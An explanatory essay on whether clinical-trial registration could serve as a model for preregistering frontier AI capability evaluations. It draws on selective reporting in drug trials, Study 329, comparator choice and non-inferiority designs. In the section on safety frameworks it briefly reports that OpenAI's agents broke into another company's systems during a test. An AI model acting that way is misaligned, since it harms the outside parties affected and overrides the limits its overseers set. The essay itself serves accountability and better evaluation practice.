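# Clinical trial registration as a model for preregistering frontier AI evaluations

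## What drug trials and AI capability evaluations have in common

Clinical trial registration means entering a trial's design and the outcomes it will measure in a public, dated database before the first participant enrolls. It is a form of preregistration, which means filing a dated plan for a study or test before its results exist. Journals and lawmakers pushed medicine to adopt registration in the 2000s because drug companies test their own products and, for decades, could look at the results before deciding which to report.

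Like drug companies, developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems, test their own products and have wide discretion over what to publish. They look for abilities that could cause great harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Whether registration could work for these tests depends partly on how similar they are to drug trials.

### An invented drug trial

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new migraine pill works. It recruits 400 adults, and a computer randomly assigns 200 to take the pill and 200 to take a placebo, a dummy pill that looks identical. These two groups are called arms. Neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking which pill. The placebo is the comparator, meaning whatever the trial compares the product with. Because the assignment is random, the arms should start out much alike, even in respects that nobody thought to measure.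 If their results later differ, the pill and luck are the two main explanations.

Before the trial starts, the company picks a primary outcome, the one measurement that determines whether the trial succeeds. It chooses the share of patients whose monthly migraine days have fallen by at least half at week 12. The doctors will also record other measurements, such as pain scores, sick days and side effects, but good results on those can't make the trial a success if it misses its primary outcome.

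At week 12, 104 of the 200 people on the pill (52%) have reached the mark, against 80 of the 200 on placebo (40%). Luck alone would produce some gap, so the company's statisticians calculate how often a useless pill would produce a gap of 12 points or more in either direction. It would happen about 2 times in 100. A trial usually succeeds if this figure is below a significance level of 5%, which with arms of this size takes a gap of roughly ten points. The 5% is the share of trials of useless pills that would pass anyway, not the chance that this pill is useless, and it holds only if each company fixed its one test beforehand.

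A trial's sponsor, the company that pays for it and is responsible for it, has a lot at stake in the result. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an essay by a physician who has worked in clinical trials, puts the research cost of an approved drug at between under $1 billion and over $2 billion. In the essay's example of a $1 billion drug, clinical trials account for about a third of the cost. Most of the people who rely on the result are outside the company. Regulators use it to decide whether the company may sell the drug, and doctors use it to decide whether to prescribe it.

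### A capability evaluation

A capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something, in this context usually something dangerous. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes three common approaches. A developer can compare a new model's scores on standard question sets with those of an older model that it already considers safe. It can test the model for a single skill, such as laboratory technique, that experts think novices lack and would need to make a weapon. Or it can have novices attempt a long part of a simulated attack, some with the model and some without, and measure how much more often those with the model succeed. This third approach is called an uplift study, and if participants are randomly assigned to use the model or not, it is effectively a randomized trial.

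Many evaluations need no human participants. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes one from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI tested an unreleased model, Astra, for skill at breaking into computers. Astra first scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers during training (contamination), so it built a second set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Astra did much better on these than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two unreported flaws. Human experts then directed it to attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack that ran commands on the host machine when the browser opened a file, and in the operating system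 it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

A success of this sort is easy to interpret because it shows that the model can break into a browser. A failure is harder to interpret because the model may lack the ability, or the testers may not have drawn it out with better prompts, tools, extra training or more computing time, a process called elicitation. The number of attempts also matters. The physician's essay applies a statistical shortcut, the rule of three: if *n* independent attempts all fail, one can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*. To claim that fewer than one team in 1,000 could get a dangerous result out of a model, a developer would need some 3,000 teams to try and fail. Ten failures in a row are still compatible with a success rate as high as about one in four.

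### Thresholds and safety frameworks

These scores matter commercially because of the safety framework that the developer has published beforehand. The framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or stop, and describes the response to each. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. If a model reaches High, OpenAI may not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet that standard.

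The thresholds, though, are written in words rather than numbers. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. No score on ExploitBench determines how many systems count as "many", and OpenAI reached its verdict on Astra by weighing benchmarks and expert tests. To reach the High threshold in biology, a model must give a novice meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 could give, so somebody has to decide what a novice could have done with those tools. In the migraine trial, by contrast, anyone who applies the 5% rule to the four counts gets the same answer.

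Frameworks of this kind are now common. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organization that tests AI models, compares twelve developers' frameworks. Nine contain capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, and lawmakers have since built on them. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, comply with it, and describe in it the thresholds they use, though developers still set those thresholds themselves. OpenAI wrote a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy the Californian law and its European counterpart.

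Developers also revise these documents. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The company released a substantially changed version in February 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July. OpenAI began rewriting its own framework in August, after Astra had come close to the Critical level, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The breach had happened a month earlier, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. There may be good reasons for all these changes, but a threshold that its owner can edit differs from a 5% rule that the whole profession shares.

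A developer whose model crosses a risk threshold has to delay work, restrict access and spend more on computing. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7, 2026 that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra and was pausing any internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1, after delaying parts of the model's development and release. It launched Astra with stronger protections two days later, alongside its *Safety overview* (2026), and at first gave only a small group of testers the most advanced cyber functions. According to Constantin, the company's new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing. In November, OpenAI released another model with a Critical rating, GPT-6 Cyber, to vetted customers only, as CNA reported in *OpenAI launches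 GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company's safety requirements slow its releases, and that it held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet them.

### The same party designs, runs and reports the test

In both industries, the party with the most to gain from a particular result designs the test, runs it and decides what to report. The migraine company chose the primary outcome and the comparator, and it will write the paper. Under OpenAI's framework, the company's own staff develop or adopt the evaluations, an internal group of leaders makes recommendations on safeguards, and senior management can accept or reject those recommendations. A board committee oversees these decisions.

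This can happen without anyone cheating, because testing involves dozens of small choices, most of them defensible either way, and people who know which answer would be convenient tend to find the arguments for it more persuasive. OpenAI, for example, had a good reason to build a second set of flaws for Astra, and the final verdict was the inconvenient one for the company, so there is little cause for suspicion. But a developer that simply disliked a first score could also find a reason to distrust it and build another test. An outsider who sees only the final write-up would have trouble telling the two cases apart.

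Drug companies at least work among outsiders who can object. The physician's essay lists ethics committees, independent boards that monitor patient safety during a trial, contract research firms, auditors and public trial databases, and says most of these have no standard equivalent in AI. That is a little too pessimistic for 2026, since OpenAI committed in August to having government agencies and some AI safety organizations test Astra. The Frontier Model Forum also advises developers to separate the staff who assess a model from the staff who build it, which helps with objectivity, although both teams still work for the same company.

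### Following one dated plan

A company that preregisters its test is still in charge of it, but can no longer make choices after seeing the results and present them as if they had come first. The migraine trial can show how, if we now assume the pill works less well than the company hoped.

On March 3 the company registers its plan in a public database, which records the date. The plan includes an analysis plan, which specifies how the statisticians will clean, score and compare the data. The first patient enrolls in April. Two years later the company announces in a published report that the pill works, and a skeptical doctor compares the report with the plan.

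| | Plan, lodged March 3 | Report, two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Primary outcome | Migraine days down by half at week 12 | Migraine days down by half at week 8 |
| Comparator | Placebo | Placebo |
| Patients | 400 | 372, with a note that recruitment was slow |
| Patients who drop out | Count as not improved | Left out of the analysis |
| Rule for success | Below 5% | Below 5% |

There are three deviations, or differences between the registered plan and what the company did or reported. The company disclosed and explained the shortfall in patients, which probably won't concern the doctor. It did not mention that it had measured the primary outcome at week 8 instead of week 12, or that it had left out people who stopped taking the pill. Week 8 may be a sensible time to measure migraine, and there are respectable arguments for leaving those people out, but the doctor now knows to ask for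 the week 12 results with every patient counted. Without the plan, she would have read a report of a successful trial and had no reason to suspect that the primary outcome had changed.

*Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, says preregistration helps distinguish prediction from "postdiction", an explanation formed after seeing the data. The paper reports that researchers who preregister can find the work slower and more stressful, but on the whole recommend it. It also found that AI research venues did not require preregistration at the time of writing.

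Some AI researchers preregister their studies voluntarily. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe what AI models can do, has a protocol on the Open Science Framework, a public repository, and lists its deviations from that protocol. The paper reports that the protocol's timestamp is earlier than the manuscript's posting. It would be more useful to readers to know that the plan came before the results, because a researcher can write a plan after the analysis and still register it before the paper comes out. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) avoids this problem with a plan for testing models that did not yet exist.

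A plan needs to be specific as well as dated. The doctor could spot the discrepancy in the migraine trial because the plan named week 12. If the plan had promised only to measure "improvement in migraine", the report would have matched it. The doctor also had to compare the two documents, since a database does not do that by itself.

### Where the two kinds of test differ

According to the physician's essay, first-phase drug trials last 1.6 years on average and third-phase trials 3.8 years, whereas a developer can run an automated AI test in hours (uplift studies take longer). A drug trial's sponsor wants to find an effect, but an AI developer may prefer that a test for dangerous abilities find none. The drug sold in pharmacies is the same substance that was tested, and a changed drug needs new studies, while developers keep altering a model and the software around it. Drug trials mainly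 measure a product's effects on the person who takes it, while many capability evaluations measure what a user could do to other people with the product.

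## How selective outcome reporting makes a drug look better

Selective outcome reporting means choosing which measured outcomes to publish, or to call primary, after seeing the results. The migraine company did this when it reported week 8 instead of week 12, which helped make a weak result look like a success. Every number in the final article may still be correct.

### The routes

The easiest way to hide a failed outcome is to leave it out. If the pill cuts migraine days but not sick days, the company can write about the migraine days at length and never mention the sick days. A failed primary outcome is harder to hide, because readers expect a trial to have one, but the company can promote a secondary outcome in its place. If the pill reduced pain, for example, the company can present pain as if it had been the primary outcome from the start.

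The company can also add an outcome that nobody planned. Trial doctors fill in long questionnaires, and the company can report the answers to any single question, or any cutoff on a scale, as an outcome after seeing that it favors the drug.

A company can also choose which time point to report. Doctors usually examine patients at many visits, and the gap between drug and placebo varies from one visit to the next, partly by luck. A company that chooses the visit after looking at all of them will tend to choose one where luck favored the drug.

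Changes to a composite outcome are harder to spot. A composite counts a patient as a success if any one of several things happens. Suppose the plan counts patients as improved if their migraine days fall by half or if they end up with fewer than two a month. If the pill does well only on the second criterion, the company can drop the first and still call the result "improvement".

A company can also decide not to publish a trial at all. Governments stockpiled the flu drug Tamiflu after trials funded by its maker, Roche, indicated that it reduced hospital stays and serious complications. Independent reviewers later found that 60% of the patient data from the large placebo-controlled treatment trials had never been published (recounted in Hughes, Van Bakel and colleagues, 2024, *Comparing the Clinical Trial Characteristics of Industry-Funded Trials and Non Industry-Funded Trials*). With those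 data included, the drug did less to prevent complications than the published trials had suggested.

### The arithmetic of many outcomes

If a drug has no effect, each outcome has a 95% chance of being non-significant at the 5% level. If a trial measures *k* independent outcomes, the chance that all of them are non-significant is 0.95^*k*, so the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95^*k*.

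| Outcomes measured | At least one significant result | At least one in the drug's favor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 23% | 12% |
| 10 | 40% | 22% |
| 20 | 64% | 40% |

The last column is lower because the usual test counts differences between drug and placebo in either direction, and half of the flukes will favor the placebo. A company would be unlikely to advertise those, so the last column is a better estimate of how often a useless drug could be reported as effective.

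A trial's outcomes are rarely independent, since they come from the same patients. Someone whose migraines ease will probably also take fewer sick days. If ten outcomes always moved together, they would amount to one, and the chance of a false success in either direction would stay at 5%. Most cases fall between independence and perfect correlation. With ten outcomes, a correlation of 0.5 between every pair lowers the chance from 40% to about 29%, and a correlation of 0.9 lowers it to about 13%. Correlation also means that when chance favors the drug, several outcomes tend to reach statistical significance together, and a reader may mistake them for independent confirmation of each other.

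The true *k* is often larger than the number of outcomes listed. If a company measures five outcomes at each of four visits and analyzes them both with and without the dropouts, it has 40 heavily correlated results to choose from. Statisticians can correct for multiple testing, most simply by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests, but a reader can do so only if the article reports that number.

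### Checking articles against hidden plans

To find out how common these practices were, researchers needed the trials' original plans. Before public registries, ethics committees, companies and regulators held most of these plans in their files. In 2004 Chan and colleagues published a comparison using the files of the ethics committees for Copenhagen and Frederiksberg in Denmark. They matched 102 trial protocols from 1994 and 1995 with 122 published articles, according to *A systematic review of comparisons between protocols or registrations and full reports* (Li, Abbade and colleagues, 2018). They could compare the primary outcomes of 82 trials, and in 51 of these (62%) the trial investigators had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome.

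Such a change doesn't prove bad faith, because researchers sometimes amend a protocol for good reasons before they have seen any results. But Chan's team also found that efficacy outcomes, which measure whether a treatment works, were more than twice as likely to be reported if they were statistically significant. Amendments made before anyone had seen the results wouldn't produce that pattern.

Li and colleagues collected 37 studies of this kind, including some from years after registration became compulsory. The share of trials with discrepancies in their outcomes ranged from 14% to 100%, probably in part because there is no agreed definition of a discrepancy.

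Files from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allow a stricter check. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must give the FDA the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, and the agency receives the protocols before the trials begin. In 2008 Turner and colleagues used these files to check the published record on 12 antidepressants. They found 74 placebo-controlled trials with 12,564 patients. *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, a critical review of the field, notes that the FDA had judged about half of the trials positive and that companies had published all but one of those.

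Of the other 37 trials in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022), journals presented only four in line with the FDA's verdict. Another 22 were never published, and 11 appeared in articles that conveyed a positive result.

This made the drugs look better than they were. A drug's effect size here is the gap between drug and placebo divided by the typical spread of patients' scores. It averaged 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files, so the published benefit was about a third too large. The distortion varied a lot between drugs. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, switching from published data to FDA data shrank the effect size by 10% for fluoxetine (Prozac) and by 41% for nefazodone. Even so, each drug still beat placebo in the team's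 analysis, Psychiatric News reported.

Turner and colleagues' 2022 update examined 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. This time, companies had published all 15 positive trials. Of the 15 others, 7 (47%) were published with their disappointing results plainly stated, up from 11% in the original study. Six did not appear in journals, and five of those tested vilazodone.

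The remaining two trials, both of desvenlafaxine, show how several choices can work together. Both had failed, and they appeared only in a combined article that pooled the patients and switched to a different method of handling dropouts. Turner calculated that pooling alone would not have produced a significant result, but pooling and the new method together did. The article reported that result in the abstract and did not discuss the separate failures until the fifth page of the results.

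Overall, effect size inflation fell from 0.10 for the older drugs to 0.05 for the newer ones, and it disappeared when the team used a narrower rule for which doses to include. This is an improvement, but four drugs of the same type provide little evidence of what caused it.

### Study 329

Study 329 is the best-documented case, because lawyers suing the drug's maker obtained thousands of pages of its internal documents. SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), ran the trial in the 1990s to test the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) in 275 adolescents with major depression. The company randomly assigned them to eight weeks of paroxetine, imipramine (an older drug), or placebo.

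The protocol named two primary outcomes and six secondary ones. The first primary outcome was the change in a patient's score on the Hamilton scale, which rates depression from 0 to 52. The second was response, which a patient met by either halving the score or finishing at 8 or below. Keller and colleagues published the results in 2001 in the *Journal of the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry*.

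The table compares the plan with the article, using figures from *Clinical trials and drug promotion* (Jureidini, McHenry and Mansfield, 2008). The *p* value is the number that the migraine company's statisticians compared with the 5% level, written here as 0.05.

| Outcome | In the protocol | In the results table of the article | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Hamilton score | Primary | Yes | 0.13 |
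| Response (score halved, or 8 or below) | Primary | Yes | 0.11 |
| Depression section of a diagnostic interview | Secondary | Yes | 0.07 |
| Clinician's overall rating, average | Secondary | Yes | 0.09 |
| Everyday functioning | Secondary | No | 0.15 |
| Self-perception | Secondary | No | 0.54 |
| Impact of illness | Secondary | No | 0.46 |
| Relapse in the follow-on phase | Secondary | No | 0.24 |
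| Hamilton score of 8 or below | No | Yes | 0.02 |
| Hamilton scale, low-mood question only | No | Yes | 0.001 |
| Diagnostic interview, low-mood question only | No | Yes | 0.05 |
| Clinician's overall rating of 1 or 2 | No | Yes | 0.02 |

None of the trial's eight planned outcomes showed a significant benefit from paroxetine. In their article, Keller and colleagues replaced four of them with four unplanned outcomes, all significant, and concluded that the drug was "generally well tolerated and effective" in adolescents.

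Switching the composite outcome did the most to hide the failure. The article defined response as the protocol had, but instead of the result for response it reported the result for a score of 8 or below, which is only half of the definition. It also falsely listed response among the outcomes on which paroxetine had beaten placebo. GSK's side pointed out in its defense that the main results table was accurate, so readers could judge for themselves. Many evidently didn't, since Jureidini and colleagues found a 2007 systematic review that still credited the trial with success on one of its two primary outcomes.

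The company said it had added the new outcomes under an analysis plan written about two months before anyone learned which patients had taken which drug, which would make the additions much easier to defend. But Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015), in *Restoring Study 329*, say they repeatedly asked GSK for evidence of this plan and never received any. For one of the four outcomes, the low-mood question from the interview, the earliest mention Jureidini and colleagues found in any document came at least eight months after the unblinding. A copy of the plan in a public, dated database would have shown whether the company chose the outcomes before the unblinding.

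The people involved may well have believed the drug worked. A senior company scientist testified that the first analysis had shown a strong trend and that "we were looking for corroborative evidence". Keller and colleagues later argued that paroxetine worked and that choosing the Hamilton scale had been their mistake.

Luck may not explain the whole result either. Jureidini and colleagues count 27 outcomes that the company tested, planned and unplanned, of which four were positive. On average, 27 independent tests of a useless drug would produce one or two significant results, and they would produce four or more only about 4% of the time. But these four outcomes were far from independent, because they all measure depression or overall condition in the same patients, and two of them measure low mood. Still, paroxetine also did slightly better than placebo on seven of the eight planned outcomes,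 so it may have had a small effect.

Any such effect was too small to matter by the company's own standard. Le Noury and colleagues reanalyzed the trial in 2015 according to the original protocol, using individual patient data that GSK had agreed to share. Hamilton scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo. The gap was 1.6 points, but the protocol had set 4 as the smallest difference that mattered. Their efficacy figures matched the company's internal report, so nobody had tampered with those data, but the two sides disagreed about which outcomes counted.

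GSK has rejected the charge that the article was false or misleading. Some of the reanalysts also had a stake in the dispute. Le Noury and colleagues disclose that one of them had testified against GSK in court cases about paroxetine and another had done paid work for a plaintiffs' law firm. These conflicts matter more for the findings on harms, which required more judgment, than for those on efficacy, where the reanalysts followed GSK's own protocol.

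Correction has been slow. In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle US charges that included unlawfully promoting Paxil for adolescents and helping to produce a misleading article. The journal attached its first warning to the article only on September 30, 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). By then other publications had cited the article 451 times. In March 2026 a judge dismissed a lawsuit seeking to force a retraction, according to Gizmodo's *Judge kills lawsuit against infamous study that might have increased teen suicides*.

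### Harms

A sponsor wants a trial to find benefits but no side effects, just as an AI developer may want a test for dangerous abilities to find none. The sponsor therefore gains from recording fewer side effects, splitting them across many categories, and enrolling too few patients for a difference to reach statistical significance.

The company's internal report on Study 329 listed more harms than the 2001 article, and the reanalysis found even more.

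| | Adverse events: paroxetine | Adverse events: placebo | Suicidal or self-injuring patients: paroxetine | Suicidal or self-injuring patients: placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 article | 265 | 207 | 5 | 1 |
| Company's internal report | 338 | 277 | 7 | 1 |
| 2015 reanalysis | 481 | 330 | 11 | 2 |

With 93 patients on paroxetine and 87 on placebo, chance alone would produce a gap as wide as 5 cases against 1 more than 10% of the time, but a gap as wide as 11 against 2 only 1% or 2% of the time. How a company counts cases can therefore decide whether a danger looks like chance. The reanalysts concede that several of the suicidal cases could be classified differently, but they coded the events without knowing which treatment each patient had received, which limits how much their own views could have biased the count.

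Le Noury and colleagues read the original forms of 31 paroxetine patients and found 159 adverse events, of which only 136 had reached the company's master list. Other events were hard to recognize because the company used its own coding dictionary, which filed suicidal thoughts and acts under "emotional lability". This did not depart from the protocol, which hadn't named a dictionary.

Grouping adverse events also made the drug's psychiatric harms look smaller. Keller and colleagues put psychiatric events in one "nervous system" category with headaches and dizziness, which are common on placebo too. In that category they reported 115 events on paroxetine and 65 on placebo, less than twice as many. Without the headaches and dizziness, the figures are 61 and 15, about four times as many. The paper also left out any type of event that affected fewer than 5% of patients, although rare harms are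 often the serious ones.

The article also played down some of the harms it did report. Eleven patients on paroxetine had serious adverse events, compared with two on placebo. A company scientist had written in a draft that worsening depression, emotional lability, headache and hostility were related or possibly related to treatment. According to the published version, the treating doctor had considered only one event, a case of headache, to be related to paroxetine.

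Keller and colleagues, and later GSK, set aside unfavorable differences in harms because they weren't statistically significant. The protocol for Study 329 had called for a plain description of the adverse events, without a significance test as the main comparison. A company has to show that its drug works, so an inconclusive result on efficacy counts against it. If it is allowed to treat an inconclusive result on harm as reassuring, it benefits from running a trial too small to detect the harm.

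Other trials have similar gaps. In Chan's Danish sample, as Jureidini and colleagues summarize it, researchers reported 50% of efficacy outcomes but only 35% of harm outcomes. Le Noury and colleagues cite a comparison of company trial summaries with journal articles for 142 studies of six psychiatric drugs. The articles omitted 94 of the 151 deaths recorded in the summaries (62%) and 8 of the 15 suicides. Turner's encouraging update covers only efficacy, so it can't show whether the reporting of harms has also improved. Safety reporting remains incomplete at least in trials of antidepressants for adolescents, according to *Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder* (Gong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026).

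## How the choice of comparator shapes a trial's result

A company that tests its drug against a weak enough comparator has no need to hide outcomes or change them afterwards. It can register a plan, follow it exactly, and report every number correctly, yet have known from the start that its drug would probably win. A significance test doesn't reveal this problem, because it can't show whether the comparator was strong enough for the win to matter.

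### Antipsychotics that beat each other

By the early 2000s several companies were selling new drugs for schizophrenia and running head-to-head trials, which compare one active drug with another. The results contradicted each other. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) examined whether the winner depended on who had paid for the trial.

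Of the 42 reports collected, 33 had company funding. Two physicians who didn't know the sponsors read the abstracts of 30 of these, with the drug names replaced by "Drug A" and "Drug B" and the doses hidden, and judged which drug did better. They agreed every time, and in 27 of the 30 abstracts the winner was the sponsor's drug. Both makers had sponsored trials for five pairs of drugs, and 18 of the 21 reports on those pairs favored the drug sold by the trial's sponsor.

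The drugs do differ somewhat. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics*, which pooled 78 studies with 13,558 participants, found olanzapine more effective than risperidone, and risperidone more effective than quetiapine. That supports two of the three claims in the 2006 title. But it also found olanzapine more effective than quetiapine, so if quetiapine beat olanzapine in a trial, luck, design or reporting probably contributed to the result.

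### Ways to weaken the rival

Two members of Heres's team also read the full reports, looking for design choices that could have helped the sponsor, and the choice of dose was a common one. By the mid-1990s, research had put the best dose of risperidone at 4 to 8 mg a day. Higher doses caused more movement problems, such as stiffness and tremor, without working any better. Risperidone's maker ran trials at 2 to 6 mg, while its competitors consistently used higher doses, and several allowed up to 12 mg. One competitor's trial ruled out 4 mg, which experts had by then come to recommend. Such a trial may count side effects accurately, but readers can learn little from those counts about risperidone as a sensible doctor would prescribe it.

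Too low a dose makes a rival drug look ineffective. Some trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg a day, although Heres and colleagues considered 20 mg the most effective dose. Others gave clozapine at an average of under 400 mg to patients whose illness had resisted other drugs, although doses of 600 or even 900 mg had worked for such patients. In the later meta-analysis, clozapine beat risperidone at doses above 400 mg, so capping the dose could plausibly change which drug does better. The rival may also spend much of a trial below its full dose if the trial lasts only a few weeks and doctors must raise the dose slowly.

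A company can avoid comparing its drug with a rival by testing it against placebo, which is reasonable if no good treatment exists. But *Use of suboptimal control arms in randomized clinical trials* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that Chinese guidelines have recommended drugs called PARP inhibitors for certain ovarian cancers since 2019, and that companies later began several trials comparing newer PARP inhibitors with placebo. Beating placebo in those trials would show that the new drug works, but it would not help a doctor much in choosing between that drug and the one she already prescribes.

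The AFFIRM trial is a less clear case. Men whose advanced prostate cancer had worsened after chemotherapy received either enzalutamide or placebo. Doctors had several other treatments at the time, none very effective, and at least 61% of the men on placebo received further therapy once their disease progressed. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment*, a 2026 review, calls the placebo acceptable but open to debate, and argues that the trial probably overestimated the survival benefit.

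An outdated comparator has a similar effect. The trial of sintilimab, an immunotherapy for lung cancer, compared it with chemotherapy, although American regulators had already approved other immunotherapies. This can happen unintentionally, because cancer trials can enroll patients for years, and the best comparator available at the start may no longer be the best by the end.

The choice of patients can also put the comparator drug at a disadvantage. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when several newer antipsychotics were first tested against it, so many potential participants had already tried it. Risperidone will probably fail again in patients it has already failed to help, so admitting them to a trial favors the new drug, which they have not yet tried. Heres and colleagues found that reports seldom said whether the trial had excluded such patients. They also question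 trials that compare a new drug's effect on weight with that of a drug already well known for causing weight gain, because the result is predictable.

In cancer trials that measure survival, the treatment patients get after their first one stops working also affects the comparison. Suppose a drug already works as a second treatment, and its maker wants to show that patients should get it first. A fair trial would compare giving the new drug first with giving the old drug first and the new drug second. If patients in the control arm (the arm that receives the comparator) never get the new drug, the trial compares early use with no use, and a survival gain doesn't show that early use is better. *Limitations in Clinical Trials Leading to Anticancer Drug Approvals* (Hilal, Gonzalez-Velez and Prasad, 2020) gives a lung cancer trial of pembrolizumab as an example. The problem seems widespread.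 Targeted Oncology's *Postprogression Access to Effective Targeted Therapy Tied to OS Benefit* (2026) describes an analysis of 52 trials of first treatments in which, on average, only 42% of control patients later received an effective therapy.

### Non-inferiority trials

A new drug can be worth having even if it works no better than an old one, because it may be cheaper, safer or easier to take. A non-inferiority trial aims to show that a new drug is not much worse than an established one, and the company has to define in advance how much worse is acceptable.

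Let *N* be the share of patients who improve on the new drug and *R* the share who improve on the rival. The company chooses a margin, *M*, the largest shortfall it will accept. The trial yields a 95% confidence interval for *N* − *R*, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data. The new drug passes if the whole interval lies above −*M*.

One standard way to set the margin is

*M* = (1 − *f*) × *E*

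where *E* is the rival's advantage over placebo in earlier trials and *f* is the fraction of that advantage that the new drug must keep. Suppose an established migraine drug helps 70% of patients and placebo helps 40%, so *E* is 30 points. If the new drug must keep at least half of the advantage, *M* is 15 points.

Suppose the new drug is useless, and a company tests it against the established one with 800 patients in each arm. The table shows the typical result if all, half or 30% of the patients in both arms take their pills.

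| Patients who take their pills | Improve on established drug | Improve on useless drug | Difference (95% interval), in points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 40% | −30 (−35 to −25) | Fails |
| 50% | 55% | 40% | −15 (−20 to −10) | Fails |
| 30% | 49% | 40% | −9 (−14 to −4) | Passes |

In the last row a useless drug passes as non-inferior. Patients who skip their pills do equally well in both arms, so they dilute the difference between the drugs. Enrolling people who don't have migraine would do the same, and so would measuring the outcome carelessly. In a trial that has to show a difference, sloppiness of this kind hurts the sponsor, because it shrinks the gap the sponsor is hoping to find. In a non-inferiority trial it can help. (An AI developer that hopes to find no dangerous uplift is in the same position.)

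The sloppy trial lacked assay sensitivity, which is a trial's ability to detect a difference that exists. A trial with only two active arms can't show by itself whether the drugs look alike because both work or because the trial couldn't have told them apart. The surest remedy is a third arm on placebo. In the last row of the table, a placebo arm would have shown the established drug beating placebo by only 9 points instead of the expected 30, and a reader would have known that something had gone wrong. But doctors can't always justify a placebo arm, particularly when patients might die without treatment. They then have to assume that the established drug worked as well in this trial as it did in earlier ones.

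A trial's plan can state how well the comparator is expected to do, so that readers can check the forecast against the result. *Performance of Control Arms in Trials Leading to FDA Cancer Drug Approvals* (Viggiano, Salomone and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for 72 trials. Each protocol had forecast how long patients in the control arm would typically live without their cancer getting worse, a figure the statisticians needed to decide how many patients to enroll. The control arm did clearly worse than forecast in 24 trials and clearly better in only 8. If the forecasts had merely been imprecise, they should have missed about equally often in each direction. Some of the drugs may owe part of their apparent benefit to a control arm that did unusually badly. The imbalance doesn't prove that anyone weakened the control arms, however, since the forecasts may have been too optimistic.

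A loose margin can undermine even a careful trial. Heres and colleagues criticize two antipsychotic trials in which a drug could have passed with just over 60% of its rival's effect. The sponsors measured that effect as the total fall in patients' symptom scores, which includes any improvement patients would have had on placebo. By the same rule, the new migraine drug would need to help only 42% of patients (60% of 70%), two percentage points more than placebo.

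### How often sponsors win

Flacco, Manzoli and colleagues (2015) looked well beyond psychiatry in *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored*. They took a random half of the randomized trials published in 2011 and found 319 that compared active treatments head to head in at least 100 people. Companies had funded 182 of these, and 82% of the company-funded trials favored the experimental treatment, compared with 63% of the rest. Companies also used non-inferiority designs, or the closely related equivalence designs, more often than other funders. Of the 57 company-funded trials with these designs, 55 succeeded (96%).

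Flacco and colleagues offer four explanations and say nobody can yet tell how much each contributes. Companies may run better trials, pay for large trials only when earlier studies suggest their drugs will win, choose comparators and outcomes that favor their drugs, or leave their failures unpublished. The first two explanations are innocent and deserve some weight. Heres and colleagues criticized company trials but thought they often had better methods than other trials. They also stressed that they couldn't prove that any of the design choices they had flagged had changed a result.

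The choice of comparator probably explains only part of the difference between company-funded trials and others. In *The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials*, Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado (2017) examined 509 trials from three leading medical journals and found larger benefits in those that companies had funded. Among drug trials, however, this difference appeared for surrogate outcomes, such as laboratory results and scans, which may not matter to a patient. There was no detectable difference for outcomes that patients experience directly, such as death or stroke.

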